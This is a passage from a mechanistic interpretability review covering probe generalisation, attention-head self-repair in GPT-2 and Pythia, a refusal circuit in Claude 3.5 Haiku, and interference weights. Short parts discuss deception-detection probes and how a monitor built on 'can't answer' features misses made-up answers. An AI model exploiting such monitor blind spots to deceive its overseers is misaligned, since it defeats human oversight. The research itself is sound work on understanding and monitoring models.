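Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models using XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On another set, OR-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

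Texts that use alarming wording for a harmless purpose combine familiar concepts in an unusual way. The probes still partly responded to the wording, even though their training data included such texts. Including examples of a competing feature in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will learn to discount that feature in other texts. However, the same probes kept working on later versions of each model, after instruction tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs), so probes may generalize better to a changed model than to changed inputs.

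A probe can fail on new data because it relied on a rival cue or because the model now represents the concept differently. Modelling competition would help only in the first case. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives evidence of a rival cue. It trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on others, such as concealed insider trading. Restricting a probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components of the training activations made it perform nearly as well as one trained on the new scenario. The useful directions had carried over, and the remaining components had caused the original probe's errors.

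Finding those components required labels from the new scenario, so this result explains the failure but doesn't readily fix it. Ranking the components by the probe's weights did not find a set that transferred better than using all of them. One might expect this from Haufe and colleagues' examples, because a component may have a large weight only to cancel something else.

In other cases, the representation itself seems to change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge mostly kept its representation. Even if a sparse code separated all competing features perfectly, a user who kept treating the same direction as "true"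 would still be misled.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. The probes performed worse on new kinds of task, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on each dataset still worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but the way they encoded it appeared to have changed.

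Probes can remain useful under some changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model mixes up which details in its context belong together. Without retraining the probes, it changed one test condition at a time, using new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interference. In all six models, the probes still identified errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.10 across the three changes.

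None of the tests on language models shows that superposition caused a probe to fail. The two-channel example has as many channels as signals, so nothing is in superposition. Its best weights still depend on how the disturbance behaved in training. If the disturbance later reached channel 2 at half strength, the weights (1, −1) would leave half of it in the result. More dimensions would not prevent this error, and a sparse code computed with the old dictionary could have the same error.

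## Removing one attention head when others compensate

SAEs and probes read activations that a language model has already computed, so their errors can occur without any competition inside the model. But parts of the model can depend on one another, which researchers often discover when they remove one part and others change in response. Much of the evidence concerns attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head copies information from some of the earlier tokens to the current position.

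### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. The researchers measured its performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

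They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that information to steer later attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues tested the three name movers by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on similar sentences that contain three different names, none repeated. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to supply the name. They called the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal "backup name movers". Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while two copied both names about equally. Anyone who judged the name movers by this removal alone would conclude that they hardly matter.

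### A head that suppresses earlier predictions

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what L10H7, one of the negative heads, does on ordinary web text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. L10H7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object sentences, the name that earlier heads predict is correct, so the same behaviour lowers the logit for the right answer.

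L10H7's output depends on what the earlier layers already predict, so a list of texts that activate it would not explain it. To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, the researchers kept only its attention to the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered the model's predictions of those tokens. They replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (how far two probability distributions differ). They could not say exactly how strongly the head would act in a given context.

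Copy suppression also accounts for 39% of the compensation from later heads in the indirect-object task. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. The backup heads instead attend less to a name that a name mover has already copied, and more to it when the name mover is removed. The signal they respond to is still partly unknown. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for the correct name from the name movers' contribution to the backup heads' input, most backup heads changed little.

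The negative heads can compensate for each other too. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, the model predicts that token less strongly, so the later negative head has less to suppress. Removing L10H7 therefore makes the later head suppress more.

### Direct effects and total effects

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. For example, if a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, removing it might lower the difference by only 0.8 because other components make up the other 1.2.

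| Number | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (direct effect) | Change the head's output and hold everything else at its original value | How much did the head itself add to this answer? |
| 0.8 (total effect) | Remove the head and let later components respond | How much worse would the model do without it? |
| 1.2 (compensation) | Subtract the second number from the first | How much did the rest of the model make up? |

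A researcher tracing where the answer came from needs the head's direct effect (2.0), while one who plans to delete the head needs its total effect (0.8). The difference of 1.2 is the net change in the other components, some of which might have gained 1.5 while others lost 0.3. The total effect can also exceed the direct effect, as with the heads that detect the repeated name, because they work mainly by supplying information to later heads.

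McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backup heads.

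In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda tested smaller parts of models on a wider range of text. They replaced the outputs of single heads in several model families, using a million tokens of training text for Pythia-1B. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

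The part of this compensation that came from layer normalisation involved no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final activation, so the factor S that the model divides it by falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If the head's direct effect was d and falls to zero, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · d.

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide. A few neurons also contributed a lot to the compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often restored a tenth of one head's direct effect, but the neurons responsible generally differ between prompts.

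### The rival answer in a logit difference

A logit difference compares the answer with one alternative. Suppose the head with a direct effect of 2.0 adds 2.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John", and subtracts 0.5 from that of "the". Its direct effect is 2.0 when "Mary" is compared with "John", but 3.0 when "Mary" is compared with "the". A second head that adds 1.5 to both names has no effect on the comparison with "John" and an effect of 1.5 on the comparison with "the". The comparison with "John" explains why the model chose "Mary" over the other name, and the comparison with "the" explains why it chose a name at all.

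The two backup heads that copy both names resemble this second head, so comparing the answer only with "John" understates their effect. In GPT-2 small, the right name was nearly always more likely than the other name, but its average probability was only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to other words. The choice of comparison therefore matters. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, instead compared the answer's logit with the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so their repair percentages are not directly comparable with those for the indirect-object task.

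Researchers who replace a head's output must also choose a second prompt to supply the replacement. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tried two choices on the indirect-object task. When the second prompt had three unrelated names, one of the heads that help detect repetition had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. When the second prompt had the same two names swapped, that head and three others like it fell out of the top 26. A name still occurs twice after the swap, so replacing these heads' outputs removes little of the information they carry.

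### Self-repair in newer and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) returned to the indirect-object task using six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They divided the compensation into three parts: weaker suppression by the negative heads, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and rescaling. They compared the models at the point where taking out name-copying heads had removed a direct effect of 0.5. The smallest model more than compensated, ending 0.05 above its original logit difference, while the largest model's logit difference fell by 0.38.

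Much of the contrast comes from the negative heads, which normally subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, leaving less suppression to release. The researchers also found that repair declines with size in OPT, another model family. These results show that a repair percentage from a small model may not apply to a larger one, but they come from one task with fixed sentence templates, so they can't establish that larger models repair themselves less in general.

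Ahmad and colleagues studied counterweights, components that oppose a signal even in an unmodified model. They tested whether such components respond in proportion to the signal or switch on when it disappears. They used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement towards their value on a matching false one, and vice versa.

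Later components responded almost in proportion to the change, with no sign of a threshold at which they switched on. Of the 81 components tested, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. (The team had chosen components whose outputs relate to words for truth or falsity, so this ratio may not hold elsewhere.) The compensation seen after an ablation therefore comes mostly from the removal of opposition that was already present. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases the team checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the methods differ. Deleting an output tends to shorten the activation, while swapping in the value from a matched statement need not.

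Layers also counteract one another in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The cosine between the two contributions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, whereas for random directions in 4,096 dimensions it would usually be within 0.02 of zero. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. It was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there. Where it does occur, a feature found in one layer's output may be partly removed by the next layer.

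Some behaviours have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits for the concept of animacy from four models, then searched the remaining connections with the same method. The search found no compact replacement, although it could have missed one spread over many components.

### Remedies and their costs

Measuring a head's effect along specific paths avoids some of the compensation. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces a head's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits. Heads outside those paths still receive the original output, so they don't compensate. The result covers only the chosen paths, so a researcher has to repeat the test for every other path that might matter.

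Path-specific effects also leave out a head's interactions with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two ways of testing a head. The first runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The second runs the model on the unrelated sentence and inserts the head's output from the original. They proved that only the second measures a path-specific effect, while the first also includes these interactions.

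For the name mover L9H9, the first test gave a loss of 0.29 and the second a gain of 2.58. The head is almost dispensable when the rest of the circuit is working, yet it can do much of the job alone. But the second test gave scores near zero to most of the heads that detect repetition, because later heads can't use their information properly without the rest of the original sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which inserting outputs finds all the components when they are alternatives to one another, and replacing outputs finds them all when they form a chain.

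A second remedy is to remove components together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and the eight backups from GPT-2 small, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. It is hard to know which heads to combine. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample, but they still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. The largest gap was 87% of the original logit difference, which means their circuit was still incomplete.

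Gong and colleagues narrowed the search for backup heads by starting from a known set of main heads, the name movers. They measured every other head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much their effects grew. With 141 other heads, this takes 284 evaluations. The ranking identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The researchers proved that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head until the main heads are removed. Attribution graphs have a similar problem with suppressed features. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already, and it is less reliable elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

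Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other heads help while the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name once it is gone. They also found that three of the four backup heads most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Removing the name movers cannot affect the output of one of these three backup heads, because it is in layer 9 with two of the name movers and the third name mover is in a later layer.

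The third remedy is to freeze later components at their original outputs while removing a head. In the opening sum, freezing all of them, along with the normalisation factor, would produce the full drop of 2.0, but the researcher could have calculated that direct effect without removing the head. Freezing only some components is more informative because it shows how much of the repair depends on those components. Gupta and colleagues did this after removing name-copying heads with similar direct effects from each Pythia model.

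| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and negative heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Most of the repair in the smallest model depended on the negative heads. In the largest model, freezing the backup heads raised the loss by 0.30, although the net change across the attention heads was only 0.07. That net change may combine larger responses that partly cancel. The table also shows that, with both groups frozen, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost twice the direct effect of the removed heads, because the components that were still free to respond did further damage. Freezing also creates combinations of activations that may never occur on real text.

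### Compensation compared with explaining away

The backup heads come closest to explaining away. In the earlier two-direction example, deleting unit 2 raised unit 1 from 0 to 0.7, because unit 2 had been accounting for evidence that both could explain. Backup heads similarly copy a name less when a name mover has already supplied it. Their response also depends on which heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the same method no longer identified the backup heads, and its AUC fell to about 0.40.

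Ahmad and colleagues found another parallel with sparse coding, where units suppress each other in proportion to their overlap. Later components tended to respond more strongly when their input weights aligned better with the direction that the main neuron writes (rank correlation 0.73). But the alignment did not predict whether a component would oppose the signal or reinforce it.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Two overlapping units in a sparse code suppress each other, whereas a transformer computes its layers in order, so a backup head in a later layer can't suppress an earlier name mover. The negative heads lower whichever repeated word the model already favours, rather than offering an alternative explanation of the sentence. Removing a name mover makes them lower that word less, but doesn't shift evidence to a rival.

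In sparse coding, the overlaps and drives determine exactly how much each unit's activity will rise when a competitor is removed. Nobody has a comparable equation for attention heads, so researchers still have to remove a head and measure the effect.

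## A refusal feature that known names switch off

Negative heads and counterweights oppose a signal that can still be measured. Suppression can also be complete, leaving a feature at zero, and a value of zero doesn't show whether the feature was close to being active. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are on by default, and features for familiar names and known answers switch them off.

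### Two names and one question

Haiku learned to guess from its training on ordinary text. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball", although Batkin is an invented name. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of such a sports figure. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

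Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features. In other texts, these features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or replies that it lacks information. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant turn on the "can't answer" features, so Haiku tends to decline before it has processed any particular name. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. In the Batkin prompt, other features push towards naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

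Jordan's name activates features specific to Jordan, which activate features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so those are inactive or weaker than in the Batkin prompt. To test this account, the team raised or lowered groups of features and recorded what Haiku then wrote. They also asked Haiku about two researchers, Josh Batson and the much better-known Andrej Karpathy.

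| Question | Change to the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | An apology |
| Batkin's sport | Raise known-answer features | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Jordan's sport | Lower known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise unfamiliar-name features | No refusal |
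| A paper by Batson | None | An apology |
| A paper by Batson | Raise known-answer features | A made-up answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | None | A famous paper that Karpathy did not write |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly lower known-answer features | A refusal |

Most of the replies changed as the account predicts, but in the fifth row, raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal values to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments are therefore good evidence that this suppression exists but weak evidence about how much of Haiku's behaviour it explains.

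The Karpathy question shows how the mechanism can fail. Several known-answer features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised the name, and they suppressed the refusal even though Haiku had no correct answer to give. A monitor that used the "can't answer" features to catch made-up answers would miss this case, because those features are suppressed whenever recognition outweighs the default refusal, whether or not the model knows the answer.

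### How an attribution graph is built

Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit with attribution graphs, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. The method begins with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In the cross-layer version Anthropic used, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

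Replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. For a single prompt, the researchers make the two match exactly. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run, and they add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. What remains between features is linear. If s is an earlier active feature and t a later one, then

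contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The pre-activation of t is the sum of the contributions from features, input tokens and error terms, plus any fixed bias. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically keeping about a tenth of the nodes and losing around 20% of the behaviour explained.

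Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from these graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the graphs fail is that they treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku had picked out 1945. Similarly, if one feature weakened another by drawing attention away from it, the graph would contain no negative arrow between them.

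### Complete suppression leaves no arrow

The graphs also omit inactive features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 1.0 from the features for assistant conversations and −1.2 from known-answer features when the name is familiar. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give the "can't answer" feature a ReLU, so a negative pre-activation becomes zero.

| | Invented name | Slightly familiar name | Famous name |
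|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from conversation features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Suppression from known-answer features | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Pre-activation | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Value of the "can't answer" feature | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Appears in the graph | Yes | Yes | No |

For the slightly familiar name, the graph shows the feature with one positive arrow of 1.0 and one negative arrow of 0.7. For the famous name, the feature is off, so the graph omits it and both arrows. The graph therefore shows suppression only when it is partial.

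The missing arrow can represent a large effect on the output. If each unit of the "can't answer" feature adds 2 to the logit for beginning an apology, removing the known-answer features from the famous-name prompt would turn the "can't answer" feature on at 1.0 and raise that logit by 2. The graph gives this route an effect of zero. The known-answer features may still appear in the graph because they also promote "Basketball", but a reader would not see that they also hold back a refusal.

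Logits don't have this problem, because a model does not cut them off at zero. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a smaller, 18-layer model completing a sentence about Jordan, basketball features raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". So a graph can show competition between two possible next words but omit competition between the features that lead to them.

Vision researchers had noticed the same asymmetry earlier. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) observed that standard interpretability tools are poorly suited to studying inhibition because the ReLU cuts off at zero. A feature that outputs zero may have received no excitation, or strong excitation and slightly stronger inhibition. They proposed studying "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. The famous name is a tense input in this sense, because it excites the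 feature by 1.0 and inhibits it by 1.2.

### Features that could have been active

Ameisen and colleagues discuss this limitation at length. A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, which is how Lindsey and colleagues examined the "can't answer" features in the Jordan prompt. But the method is attractive partly because it can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of, and a researcher can't inspect tens of millions of inactive features one by one.

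Ameisen and colleagues mainly address this by comparing pairs of prompts, which they expect to be important in many future analyses. The Jordan and Batkin questions differ only in the surname, so a feature that is active in one but not the other is a good candidate for suppression. The choice of pair limits what a researcher can find, because a feature suppressed in both prompts will not show up. A feature can also be silent in one prompt because it receives no excitatory input there, so the researcher still has to break down a candidate's pre-activation to check whether it was suppressed.

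They also suggest ablating active features one at a time and looking for silent features that turn on. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 such tests, which would still miss some cases. If two known-answer features each contributed −1.2 to the "can't answer" feature's pre-activation, removing either could leave it at −0.2, and the feature would stay off. Testing every pair would take about 11 million runs. Fully dormant backup heads pose the same problem. It may well arise here too, since Lindsey and colleagues found several known-answer and known-entity features acting together.

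*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced connections between features by ablation, in models of biological cells rather than language. It reports 52,116 significant effects from ablating 120 features. In about 20% of these effects, removing the first feature made the later one more active, and the share ranged from 11% to 35% across four combinations of model and data. (The study calls these effects "excitatory" because the ablation increased activity, though such a connection would usually be called inhibitory.) Release from suppression was therefore common in these models, but the figures may not carry over to language models.

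*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends attribution graphs to image generators and builds each graph around one chosen feature. It breaks down the feature's pre-activation, so the graph is still informative when the feature is off. For the famous name in the example, the graph would list contributions of 1.0 and −1.2. This solves the problem for the chosen feature but not for those before it, because only active features can be sources in the graph. The graph would therefore miss disinhibition, as in the three-unit sparse coding example, where one unit raises another's activation by silencing a third.

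Modelling a feature's connections also helped Mazur and colleagues when they tried to correct colour priors, a generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same number of features to adjust, adjusting those chosen from the graph of connections succeeded more often than adjusting the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than adjusting features chosen because they were active together with the target.

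### Models that answer first

In Haiku, refusal is the default and knowledge removes it, but this arrangement may not be typical. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no definite answer or whose supporting text was missing. They sorted tokens by whether they begin an expression of uncertainty, then calculated a margin by taking the highest logit among tokens that don't and subtracting the highest among those that do. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. On unanswerable questions, the margin was zero or higher 27% of the time on average.

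To find the components responsible, they gave every attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate and trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed the gates open or shut and kept the components whose gates resisted, a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which served as a correction that was often too weak. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

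This looks like the opposite of Haiku's circuit, although the two findings could be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues add up what whole heads and layers contribute to the output, and a suppressed refusal feature contributes nothing. The late correction might therefore be weak because the model never had much of a signal to abstain, or because earlier features suppressed that signal. Nguyen and colleagues' questions also differ from those about Batkin and Jordan, since many lack an answer for reasons unrelated to an unfamiliar name.

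A small classifier trained on the competing components' individual activations decided between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the sign of the margin did. The margin adds support and opposition into one number, which loses the difference between a question that produces little of either and one that produces a lot of both.

Suppression is only one way a model can avoid a wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares paired runs with and without a negation and finds evidence of both "suppression" and "construction", in which the model builds a representation suited to the negated statement. Construction contributed more. Comparing runs reduces the risk of missing features that are inactive in one of them, but the SAE latents were sometimes hard to interpret, and in some cases the reconstruction error accounted for the whole effect.

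### Connections that arise only from overlap

Each of these graphs describes one prompt. In a joint review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call them "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A more ambitious approach is to read a feature's connections straight from the model's weights. These connections are the same for every prompt and include those to inactive features, so this approach might help with the problem such features pose.

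Along the direct route through the residual stream, the weight between two features is the inner product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction the second one reads. Superposition forces many of these directions to overlap, so unrelated features have nonzero weights between them, which Anthropic's researchers call interference weights. In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B's activations, 30 million random directions would include nearly 50 whose overlap with any given direction exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, by chance rather than because of anything the model had learned.

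Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, report that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they repeated the training from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were independent of those in the first run. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them.

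Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", which requires predicting "E" after the token "IN". But of all the weights from "IN" to possible next tokens, the largest is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

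Such a weight can survive training because it rarely changes the result. Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effect on one possible next token as the average of ½·c²·p(1 − p), where c is the weight's contribution to the token's logit and p is the token's probability. A contribution of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A contribution of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.02, 10,000 times as much. Ranking the weights from "IN" by this measure moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second.

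Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the model's prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. But there are about 331 million weights between features, so roughly 99 million remain, while the model itself has only 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half of all the weights helped on average, and some harmful ones had larger effects than many helpful ones. Filtering out interference therefore makes one feature's connections easier to read, but the model as a whole is still complicated.

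### Suppression that looks like interference

Filtering is hardest for negative weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × (average of a_s·a_t) / (average of a_t).

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features. The adjustment removes many meaningless connections between features that are never active together. But if known-answer features completely silence a "can't answer" feature, they are never active at the same time as it either. The average product of their activations is then zero, and so is the adjusted weight, however strong the suppression. Ameisen and colleagues point out that filters based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory connections for this reason.

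A large negative weight between two features does not by itself show that one suppresses the other in practice. Olah and colleagues trained another small network on two sets of features, with only one set active at a time. Some weights between the sets were very large and negative, even though no feature in one set ever had to suppress an active feature in the other.

Turner and colleagues handle this by taking the later feature's current value and subtracting the value it would have without the weight's contribution. For the famous name, this gives 0 − 1.0 = −1.0, the full amount of the suppression. If the same contribution of −1.2 reached a feature with no drive, the feature would be at zero with or without it, so the measured effect would be zero. The calculation distinguishes a feature that is being suppressed from one that would be inactive anyway. A method that follows only active features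 gives zero in both cases.

One feature in their model responds to line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but together these add little more than a constant. Attention supplies a similar signal at line breaks and at other blank spaces, but strong negative weights from the other blank spaces cancel the signal there. Someone who labelled the feature from its largest positive weights alone would not discover how it picks out line breaks.

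The calculation takes a lot of compute, and Turner and colleagues do not expect their measures to scale well to the largest models. The calculation also removes only one weight at a time, so, like single ablations, it can miss suppression that several features provide redundantly.

### Negatively correlated latents in Gemma

An easier way to look for competition is to find latents that tend not to be active on the same prompts. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) applies this method to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. It tests whether rivalry, defined as a strong negative correlation between two latents, increases when the model is uncertain.

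Harshavardhan had the model answer factual questions from the PopQA dataset 20 times each and measured how much the first word varied. This produced 200 questions with varied answers and 200 with consistent ones. At each of 13 layers, Harshavardhan took the latents' values at the last token of each question, kept up to 300 latents that were active on average, and correlated every pair. The rivalry score is the fifth percentile of these correlations. At layers 0 and 12, the negative correlations were significantly stronger for the questions with varied answers.

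The reported p-values, as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁶, overstate the evidence because the pairs of latents are not independent observations. The 300 latents form 44,850 pairs, and each latent belongs to 299 of them. The result at layer 0 is especially hard to interpret. Harshavardhan describes this layer as coming before any attention. If so, the activation at the last token contains no information about the earlier words, so a difference there can't reflect uncertainty about the question.

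Even a reliable negative correlation would not show that one latent suppresses another. Suppose one latent responds to questions about capital cities and another to questions about authors. Each is active on a quarter of the questions, and no question concerds both topics. If each latent has a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise, their correlation is −0.33, although neither affects the other. The uncertain questions could have produced stronger correlations because they covered a different mix of topics. Absorption would also make a general latent and a specific one negatively correlated among the words they share, without any suppression in the language model.

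Suppression also does not always produce a negative correlation. If a shared input x sets latent A to x and latent B to x − 0.5A, then B equals 0.5x, so the two are perfectly correlated even though raising A alone would lower B. A latent suppressed on every question would not enter the analysis, because the study keeps only latents with some average activity.

Harshavardhan also tried to show that the rival pairs affect the model's answers by adding the difference between the two latents' directions to the activation, for 20 pairs at layer 10. The answer changed on 20% of prompts, compared with 14% for a random direction, an average gap of three of the 50 prompts per pair. The rival direction had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs. Layer 10 was not one of the two layers with a significant difference.

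The random direction is also a weak comparison, because directions that an SAE has learned are likely to affect the model more than random ones, whether or not the latents compete. Comparing rival pairs with equally active but uncorrelated pairs would have been more informative. A changed answer shows only that the direction affects the output. Testing for suppression requires raising one feature and measuring the other at a later layer, since an SAE's latents don't interact within a layer.

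A third experiment used rivalry to predict whether an answer was correct. The AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.81 when the predictor was the probability the model gave its most likely next token. Calculating a correlation requires many prompts, so for a single question Harshavardhan instead used the fifth percentile of the cosines between the directions of the 50 most active latents, and acknowledges that this is a proxy. It measures how far the active latents' directions oppose one another, which may be a useful sign of uncertainty, but it leaves out any latent that a rival has switched off.
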